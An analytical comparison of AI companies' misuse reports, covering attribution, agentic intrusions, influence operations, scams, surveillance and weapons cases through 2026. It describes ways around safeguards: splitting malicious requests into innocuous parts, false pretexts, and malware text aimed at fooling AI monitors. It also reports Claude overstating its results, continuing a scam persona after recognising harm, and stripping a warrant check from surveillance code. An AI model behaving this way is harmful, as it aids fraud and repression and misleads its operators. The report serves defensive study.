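# Anthropic's threat intelligence reports compared with OpenAI's and Google's reports on AI misuse

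## How the three companies came to publish misuse reports, and how the reports are made

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build and sell access to large language models, which power Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respectively. All three publish misuse reports, which describe harmful activity that the company found on its own models and what it did about it. Security researchers call the people behind such activity threat actors. In these reports, they range from state-backed hackers to fraudsters working alone, and the harms include computer break-ins, scams, propaganda and surveillance.

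OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), a short example, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned and that "very likely originated in Russia". The operators had used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that gave a street address in Israel. OpenAI's investigators followed the posts to the institute's website, checked 36 articles linked to its supposed experts, and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. They judged that the campaign had reached a fairly small audience, and said they could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

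### Origins and timetable

OpenAI began publishing misuse reports on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, which came from joint work with Microsoft's threat intelligence team. OpenAI had closed the accounts of five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly looked up public information, translated texts, looked for coding errors and run basic coding tasks. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its best model at the time, added little to what attackers could already do with ordinary tools. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish reports on its disruption of misuse.

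OpenAI next took up influence operations, which are efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Its first report on them, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), came out in May. Starting with *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) in October, the company published a report every four months through June 2026. Most of these covered several cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the June edition, had ten, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published a year later, had two.

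Since then OpenAI has favoured short reports on one or two operations. It published *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), on a scam network in Cambodia, on 31 July and the Burke Institute report on 25 August. On 8 October it exposed two operations together. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and Iranians ran a group of invented journalists.

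Google's series comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), a team that tracks hackers and influence operations across the internet. In January 2025 it published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025), on how government-backed actors used the Gemini web application. TechTarget reported that the research ran during 2024 and found state hacking groups from more than 20 countries. An update in November 2025, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025), gave the series its present name. Four more trackers followed in 2026, on 12 February, 11 May, 8 September and 16 November. GTIG called the February tracker, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), a "quarterly report".

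Anthropic started last and publishes least often. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) has March in its title but came out on 23 April. That August, Anthropic (2025) said it planned to release such reports regularly. In November it documented a single espionage campaign, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed ten months later. That report, dated September, covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival).

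### From detection to publication

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share. OpenAI and Google describe much the same sequence in different words.

The companies get their leads from several sources. Anthropic relies on detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. OpenAI opened its inquiry into the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp. For its January 2025 report, Google's GTIG used its knowledge of established hacking groups to find them on Gemini, according to SC Media.

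Investigators then read the actor's requests, with help from language models, and try to establish their purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group combined the models with analysts' own review, and OpenAI said as early as 2024 that its teams used the company's models to pursue leads and assess intentions. Threat actors sometimes reveal far more than they intend. In one of the June 2026 cases, the operators asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, from which OpenAI learned their objectives and their plans for keeping fake accounts active. An Iranian group that Google tracks as TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that this mistake helped it disrupt the wider campaign.

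The companies hedge most about attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation. The evidence is usually circumstantial. In June 2026 OpenAI pointed to prompts in Simplified Chinese and terms typical of China's public security system, but could not say which institution the operators worked for. Sometimes the evidence is stronger. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connected a set of accounts to hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked, in part because the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

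Disruption mostly means closing accounts. A ban cuts the actor off from one company's model, but the actor may come back or go elsewhere. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* included an operation of likely Russian origin that had returned after an earlier ban, and OpenAI has observed that scam centres very often restart with a few changes after a disruption. Stolen access keys complicate bans further, because the account belongs to a victim. In 2026, Anthropic encountered suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who had stolen AI access keys from their victims and used one for roughly three weeks of further attacks.

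The companies use what investigators learn to update their safeguards, especially classifiers, the automated filters that flag or block harmful requests. After one malware case in 2025, Anthropic added new methods for detecting when users upload, modify or generate malicious code (Anthropic, 2025). Google passes its findings to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, which adjusts both the classifiers and the model. GTIG reports these adjustments in nearly the same sentence for many cases, but gives no measure of how much they helped.

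The last step is sharing the findings, which the companies do largely in private, apart from the published reports. Anthropic gave its August 2025 findings, including indicators of misuse, to safety teams at other organisations, and OpenAI passed signals from the Cambodian case to industry partners and authorities.

### What each company can see

Anthropic and OpenAI can read the prompts an actor sends to their models, often before an operation goes live. This helps them judge how much the actor could have done unaided, which is hard for outside investigators to do. Anthropic wrote in its August 2025 report that a malware author could not have implemented or repaired core components without Claude. But the companies can't see what happens to a model's answers after they leave the platform. Anthropic banned the accounts in the cases from its first report but could not confirm whether anyone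 had used the results, according to the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI can make up some of this loss when it investigates propaganda, because propaganda has to appear in public. Its staff found the Burke Institute posts on five platforms and could check how many people had viewed them.

Anthropic can see more of an attack when the use is agentic, meaning that the model carries out a chain of actions with tools. When Claude itself runs commands on a victim's system, the session log also records the break-in. This probably explains how Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations that one Russian espionage actor had targeted. (Anthropic calls this actor GTG-20006; GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", is its label for actors it has seen abusing AI.) For some outcomes, Anthropic still has only the attackers' account. Hackers who broke into an energy company said that they could control the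 current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and Anthropic reports this as their claim.

When an actor uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described actors who had also used, or tried to use, another American lab's models. In October 2025, OpenAI found an operation using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's records did not include anything those generators produced.

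Google has the widest view of the three. It owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them, and GTIG follows hacking groups whether or not they touch a Google product. It can therefore sometimes match prompts to consequences. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw an actor it labels UNC6418 use Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards saw the same actor send phishing messages to all of those accounts. (UNC marks a cluster of activity that analysts have not yet classified; APT, for "advanced persistent threat", marks an established group.)

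The trackers also cover attacks that did not involve Gemini. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a flaw unknown to the software's maker. GTIG did not believe that they had used Gemini, but had "high confidence" that some AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. It inferred this from the code, which had a textbook style and an invented severity score. Such evidence is weaker than a record of prompts. It can support the conclusion that a model was used, but gives little indication of which model it was or how much of the work the humans did themselves.

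Google's later reports look further beyond Gemini. Google describes the September and November trackers as covering "Gemini and other non-Google tools". CyberInsider reported that, for the September tracker, GTIG drew on Mandiant's investigations and found an attacker's exposed server, with a dashboard that could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Outside the series, GTIG and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) on 30 October, with advice for organisations facing intrusions run through AI attack frameworks. Much of this is general threat reporting, and only the Gemini portion is misuse reporting in the strict sense. GTIG still doesn't see everything, even with these wider sources. In both February and May, it said it had not found any of the propaganda that influence actors had sought from Gemini being circulated.

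### How the reports differ in form

The table compares recent practice. Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as domains or file signatures, that let others detect the same operation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Irregular: three reports in 2025, one in September 2026 | Every four months from October 2024 to June 2026, then shorter reports in July, August and October | Roughly quarterly since November 2025 |
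| Length | From one case to the size of a short book (September 2026) | 14 pages in June 2026; a web article for a single operation | 44 and 32 minutes' reading for the September and November 2026 trackers, by Google's estimate |
| Naming of actors | Own GTG numbers, with links to publicly known groups | Own nicknames for operations; security firms' names for some hackers | APT and UNC labels; own names for malware |
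| Confidence | "Suspected", "consistent with" | "Likely", "very likely" | Flat statements for established groups; "suspected", "likely" or "high confidence" elsewhere |
| Indicators of compromise | Given with cases in September 2026 | No list in June or August 2026; websites and channels named in the text | Tables of attack techniques but no list of indicators in May 2026 |
| Failed safeguards | Claude carried out parts of intrusions | Refusals and partial answers, described case by case | Gemini gave usable help after a false pretext |

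The last row needs explanation because the companies admit failure in different ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group explicitly described one episode in 2025, in which Gemini declined to help a China-linked actor find weaknesses in a compromised system, then supplied useful information once the actor gave an innocent reason for asking. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but had given another user about 500 words on managing data for a system to monitor public opinion online, without suggesting how to collect the data. Anthropic's admissions are mostly implicit in the cases it describes, since a group cannot have Claude run commands inside a victim's network unless the safeguards fail to stop it at that moment.

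### Selected cases and missing totals

Each company chooses the cases it publishes, and none says how many it chose from. The reasons for choosing also change. Anthropic called the examples in its first report "representative of broader patterns", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and presented them as the most notable and novel it had identified. Comparing the two reports therefore can't show whether the average misuser of Claude had become far more dangerous, because Anthropic chose illustrative cases for the first and deliberately extreme ones for the second.

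A company's own interests can also affect what it chooses to publish. OpenAI devoted its whole June 2026 report to two campaigns that had drawn little authentic engagement. One attacked the building of data centres for AI, and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. The company said the targeting mattered because of the operators' intentions, not because of any effect on public opinion. That is a reasonable ground for publishing, but it doesn't indicate how common such campaigns are.

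Case counts therefore cannot be used to compare the companies, or to track one company over time. OpenAI's count fell from ten cases in June 2025 to two in June 2026 because the subject was narrower, so the drop does not measure how much misuse there was. What counts as a case also varies. An OpenAI case is usually one cluster of accounts with a common purpose. Anthropic's GTG-50014 covers several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, while Google's February 2026 tracker discusses the Iranian group APT42 under both phishing and malware development. OpenAI has also republished old cases on separate web pages, so a careless count would include them twice.

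Even if all three companies counted cases in the same unit, their totals would depend on how hard each one looks for misuse, how many people use its models, and whom it allows to use them. A company with better detection would report more cases from the same amount of misuse. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, so people there appear in its records only if they disguise their location. To estimate a rate of misuse, an outsider would need at least the number of accounts each company investigated and banned over a fixed period, sorted by type of harm under shared definitions, and an estimate of how much misuse the detectors miss.

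## What each company says AI does for hackers

Language models might give hackers new abilities, or only help them do familiar things faster and to more victims. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that its models made attackers faster but gave them no new offensive abilities. Google held the same view in January 2025 but has since reported malware that queries a model as it runs, and partly autonomous attacks. Anthropic instead emphasizes attackers who have the model carry out much of the break-in.

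### OpenAI: old methods, done faster

OpenAI summed up its October 2025 findings by saying that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks". By then it had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds, and had repeatedly found people fitting AI into their existing routines rather than building new ones around it.

The report described three hacking cases. Russian-speaking criminals used ChatGPT to develop malware (malicious software) for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for components that each looked harmless and probably assembled them elsewhere. Korean-language operators wanted help with malware and phishing emails. A Chinese-language group wrote phishing messages in several languages and fixed its hacking tools, but left implausible contact details in its email signatures.

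In each case OpenAI found no evidence that its models had provided abilities beyond what was already publicly available. This is a sensible test for such requests, because refusing to write code that an attacker can find in public does little more than delay the attacker, and it denies a useful answer to legitimate programmers who ask similar questions.

However, the test does not account for labour. Someone who could in principle find every component in public may lack the time or skill to combine them. OpenAI's models also did not run any of the Russian-speaking developer's tools, so that case does not show what an agent could add.

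OpenAI's reports from June to October 2026 included no new hacking cases to check the October 2025 finding against. That finding also predates most of the evidence that Google and Anthropic now rely on.

### Google: from productivity aid to autonomous attacks

Google's position in January 2025 was close to OpenAI's. According to TechTarget, GTIG found that Gemini had made threat actors somewhat more productive but had not given them novel capabilities. Google's *AI risk and resilience* later described state-backed groups of that period as "largely unsuccessful" in getting past the safeguards.

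The November 2025 tracker reported a new kind of malware, which requests commands or code from a language model while running on a victim's computer. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, and security software can learn to recognise them. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, had used one of the new programs, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL collected documents and system information using commands written by Qwen, a model anyone can download, and not by Gemini. GTIG had not previously seen malware query a model in a live operation.

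Another program, PROMPTFLUX, did use Gemini. Its author meant it to keep rewriting its own code to avoid antivirus software, but it was unfinished and could not compromise a victim's device. GTIG listed five malware families with novel AI features and had seen three of them in real operations. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to mislead AI-based security tools. These programs were new more in design than in effect, since a human programmer could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands in advance. The same report described a suspected Chinese actor using Gemini throughout an intrusion, but GTIG still compared this with its January finding of productivity gains.

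In February 2026 Google wrote that threat actors were "beginning to show interest" in building agentic tools. Three months later Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported the planned mass attack for which criminals had probably used AI to find and exploit a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker). The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication on a popular tool for managing computer systems. According to GTIG, a model might find such a flaw when conventional scanners do not, because scanners look for crashes and mishandled data. This code worked as written, but its developer had made a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and language models are increasingly able to spot that kind of contradiction. GTIG warned the maker and may have prevented the attack.

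This is Google's best evidence that AI gives hackers a new ability, because the attackers could not have looked the flaw up. However, GTIG could judge the model's role only from the code. The same report described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen and received instructions on where to tap. But GTIG wrote that threat actors most commonly used models as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting.

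The September 2026 tracker moved on to describing whole campaigns. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login credentials from it, all in under six hours. CyberInsider reported that the attackers were financially motivated and had combined an AI coding chatbot with prepared instructions. SecurityWeek reported that a Chinese state-backed group was experimenting with an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them.

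### The threshold Google announced in November 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) subtitled its next tracker *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its analysts said the threat had reached "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved (reported in Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*). GTIG also made the narrower claim that threat actors had automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

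The two statements are consistent if people were absent from only part of the attack. News coverage sometimes missed this distinction. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described an attack that AI ran with no human at any stage, but the words he quoted from Google cover only finding and exploiting flaws.

The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. It held data stolen from victims and a system called exploit_agent, which linked several AI agents to both commercial and locally run models. When a software maker released a patch, the system worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote code to exploit that flaw, and launched it at systems that had not yet installed the patch. Otto reported that Google described the operators as Russian-speaking based on comments in the code, but did not name a group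 or a state. The victims' data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

This is good evidence that someone built and used the system, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. One comment in the files called it a "pilot". The server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to compromised sites, so some of the stolen data may not have come from unattended attacks. Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

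Google played down how new the methods were. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told the press that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and at a much larger scale. According to Markovic, GTIG found that the new attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

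GTIG also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. That increase is harder to reconcile with the emphasis on known flaws, but the count alone doesn't show how many of those zero-days attackers used AI to find.

### Anthropic: the model as operator

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. An attack can therefore involve a lot of uplift without using any new techniques.

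Anthropic's August 2025 report gave the first prominent example. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands reached about $500,000. Claude helped the criminal break into networks, choose which data to take, calculate the ransom amounts and write the demands. Anthropic argued that one person had done what would otherwise have taken a team.

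Three months later, Anthropic reported on GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

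Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 to see whether such cases were part of a wider pattern. They selected accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so the sample does not represent everyone Anthropic banned. They matched each account's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions.

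Guru and colleagues also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added these components rather than multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a substantial score. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

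Most of the actors wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network). Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Over the same period, requests for help developing tools became less common, while requests for help inside a victim's network became more common. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk.

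These figures support OpenAI's account more than Anthropic's best-known cases do, since most attackers still used the model as an assistant before the attack. They also show a shift towards the kind of use that Anthropic emphasises. But the study cannot establish how much AI helped the attackers, because it has no comparison group of attackers working without AI and its scores include Anthropic's own judgement of how much the model contributed.

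Guru and colleagues also cautioned against equating autonomy with danger. Four-fifths of the actors used Claude Code, but those who used only the chat window posed about the same risk as those who used agentic tools. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors used a similar number, but the researchers gave it the maximum score of 100. They attributed its danger to the software its operators had built around Claude, which let the model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next.

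By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to individuals. Its leading example was GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor that had targeted more than 20 organisations. The evidence was consistent with public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Most of its targets were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and it was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

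GTG-20006's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders normally slow spies down by detecting their tools, because the spies then have to spend time making new ones. Anthropic argued that automation, "at least in theory", shifts this burden back to the defenders. The people behind GTG-20006 mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. Across the operations in the report, people still set the targets and reviewed what had been stolen.

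### The dispute over GTG-1002

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's November 2025 report. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, pointed out that it included no indicators of compromise, so defenders could not look for the campaign in their own records or check the company's account. He also saw nothing new in the attackers' methods. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do so much of what they asked when everyone else gets refusals and invented answers. Daniel Card, a security practitioner, dismissed the report as marketing.

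The objection about missing evidence was sound. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but nobody outside those private exchanges could test its account. Anthropic also had to correct one of the more striking figures in its announcement, which originally said Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

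Tentler's doubt is harder to assess. Anthropic had reported that Claude invented results, but an attacker can tolerate many failures if a few attempts succeed. The 80 to 90 per cent figure also depends on what one counts. An agent may send thousands of small requests while a person makes a few decisions, and the person's choice of target may matter more than all the requests together. People could therefore have been essential to the campaign even if the figure is accurate.

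Anthropic sells AI, and its report encouraged security teams to use AI for defence. Google has a similar commercial interest. It presented its November 2026 findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Google security product. These interests are a reason to want evidence that others can check, though they do not make either company's findings false.

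Anthropic disclosed much more about GTG-20006 in September 2026 than it had about GTG-1002. It named seven pieces of malware, gave indicators of compromise, quoted one operator's online name and described what AI did at each stage. It also pointed to a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of stealing data and delivering malware, which Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. Outsiders can therefore check much more of this case, but they still can't verify how the work was divided between Claude and its operators, because only Anthropic has the session records.

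### How far the three answers have converged

By late 2026, Google and Anthropic were describing much the same change. Google found familiar break-ins happening faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic wrote that it was less worried about AI's ability to produce exploits than about the speed and breadth AI gave attackers across a whole operation. Both companies saw attackers using freely available frameworks such as PentAGI. Markovic reported that the FBI also warned on 13 November that attackers had been using a similar framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

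Part of the remaining difference between Anthropic and OpenAI comes from what each company counts as a new capability. OpenAI compared its models' answers with what an attacker could find in public, while Anthropic compares what the attacker achieved with what the same attacker could have achieved alone. The two standards can lead to different judgements of the same attacker without either being wrong. GTG-1002 relied on openly available security-testing tools, so it gained little that was new by OpenAI's standard, but it gained a great deal by Anthropic's because Claude did work that would have occupied a team of skilled people.

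Anthropic goes further, writing that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. If an unskilled person can now run a campaign that used to need experts, that person has gained a new capability, even if the best hackers have not. The 832-account study offers some support, since an actor's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. But Anthropic judges from an actor's prompts whether that actor would have failed without Claude, and outsiders cannot independently test that judgement.

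Some of the disagreement is about facts. OpenAI's models supplied pieces of code in October 2025, whereas Claude ran commands inside victims' networks. This difference may come from the companies' products, safeguards and choice of cases, or from timing, because models have improved quickly. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any hacker directing it, according to Mancini. This was an accident, not misuse, but it shows that OpenAI's newer models can do far more in an attack than its 2025 cases suggested. Google's zero-day of May 2026 would also count as a new capability under OpenAI's own test, if GTIG is right that a model helped find it.

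## Which other harms each company reports

All three companies report influence operations and distillation as well as hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish detailed cases of scams and surveillance. Only Anthropic has devoted sections of a misuse report to conventional weapons and biology.

### Influence operations

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Its six categories describe how far content spreads beyond the operators' own accounts:

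- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform.
- Category Two: it appears on several platforms without reaching outside audiences, or reaches several communities on a single platform.
- Category Three: it reaches outside communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: established media, such as newspapers or radio stations, carry it.
- Category Five: celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
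- Category Six: it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

In October 2026 OpenAI rated the Russian operation in Latin America Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", an invented person through whom the Russians apparently controlled their fake research centre. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk reported that its local employees had apparently done much of the published research in good faith.

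The operators also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, as Lautman (2026) described in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*. The Peruvian press covered one such event, at a school in Lima. Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026) reports that a writer in Poland used the story in July to accuse Ukrainian diplomats of promoting nationalism.

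ChatGPT had a small part in most of this. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Such reports are weak evidence of success, because operators have a reason to exaggerate. The Polish article is better evidence, since it shows that the story spread.

Anthropic gave its highest rating, Category Four, to an operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking actor in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce stories with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station, broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the station in 2017. The actor also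 had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommend which staff to fire. The actor asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them, but Claude refused.

Anthropic linked this actor to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly took over in late 2023. Politology may also have run Dark Clark. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи* presents this as the researchers' finding, but Lautman described only a possible connection to the wider network.

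Google's May 2026 tracker found that AI had given influence operations no breakthrough capability. The two high ratings don't contradict this, because the Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spread, not how much AI contributed. Dark Clark relied on duped employees and real newspapers, and the Central African operation on a radio station that already had listeners. By contrast, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but reached only Category Two. AI made the articles easier to produce but did not bring readers. Anthropic found the same in most of its cases, and content reached the widest real audiences where state media distributed it.

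Alongside Dark Clark, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that also depended on existing outlets. It used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real media published under made-up journalists' names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

The ratings are only roughly comparable between companies. Of Anthropic's nine influence cases in September 2026, one was in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Anthropic did not rate the ninth, which was on Russian state media. One of the Category Three cases was a fake-news operation in Bangladesh whose videos appeared on several platforms, though Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. OpenAI had earlier put similar activity by Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, in Category Two because it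 was on multiple platforms but had not reached a wider audience.

New evidence can also change a rating. OpenAI put an operation called Stop News in Category Three in 2024, largely because it seemed to have partnered with other organisations, but later concluded that these partnerships were probably fictional. By August 2025 the main X account of one of the operation's brands had 172 followers. OpenAI placed the Burke Institute campaign at the low end of Category Three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings, but did not address UNICEF's denial that UNICEF was a partner.

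### Scams

OpenAI's scam cases mostly involve people using ChatGPT to write and translate. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI found that scammers wanted messages that were more engaging and "less obviously non-native" than those of traditional scams. One group ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and pressed them to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI estimated that the group probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, Reuters reported (Sophia, 2026). Other scammers posed as law firms and American law enforcement to approach people who had already lost money to fraud. That summer OpenAI also acted against the Cambodian scam network.

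Claude played a larger role in Anthropic's main fraud case. A China-based studio used it to build more than 20 dating apps and to hold the conversations on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Users paid for continued matching and messaging. The studio also paid real people, about one for every three personas, to make the video calls that Claude could not.

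The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, so the deception was not visible within a single conversation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. This is a clearer safeguard failure than writing an advertisement for a scammer, because Claude continued after identifying the harm.

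OpenAI's victim figure estimates how many people lost money, while Anthropic's figure of 25,000 counts people who talked to a persona. Some of those people may have spent nothing, and Anthropic did not estimate the losses.

### Surveillance, weapons and biology

Both OpenAI and Anthropic report surveillance by governments. OpenAI's October 2025 report had a chapter on abuses linked to authoritarian states, with China as the example. In February 2026, OpenAI described what it considered a large, sustained effort by Chinese law enforcement to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

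Anthropic's September 2026 report covers more of this activity and includes cases where Claude built the systems. Its surveillance section describes Chinese and Iranian operations against dissidents and minorities, a commercial vendor that profiled social media users, and a platform for Mali's state intelligence service. A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for the Malian platform, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models and kept operating.

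Anthropic was unusually direct about failed safeguards in this section, writing that they "did not perform uniformly" in cases involving Chinese security bodies. In one case, Claude first refused but then helped name ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In an Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped with the surveillance software itself.

The conventional weapons section has six cases: three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and another family of missiles. It used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had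 gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and it is unclear how much Claude's help advanced the programme.

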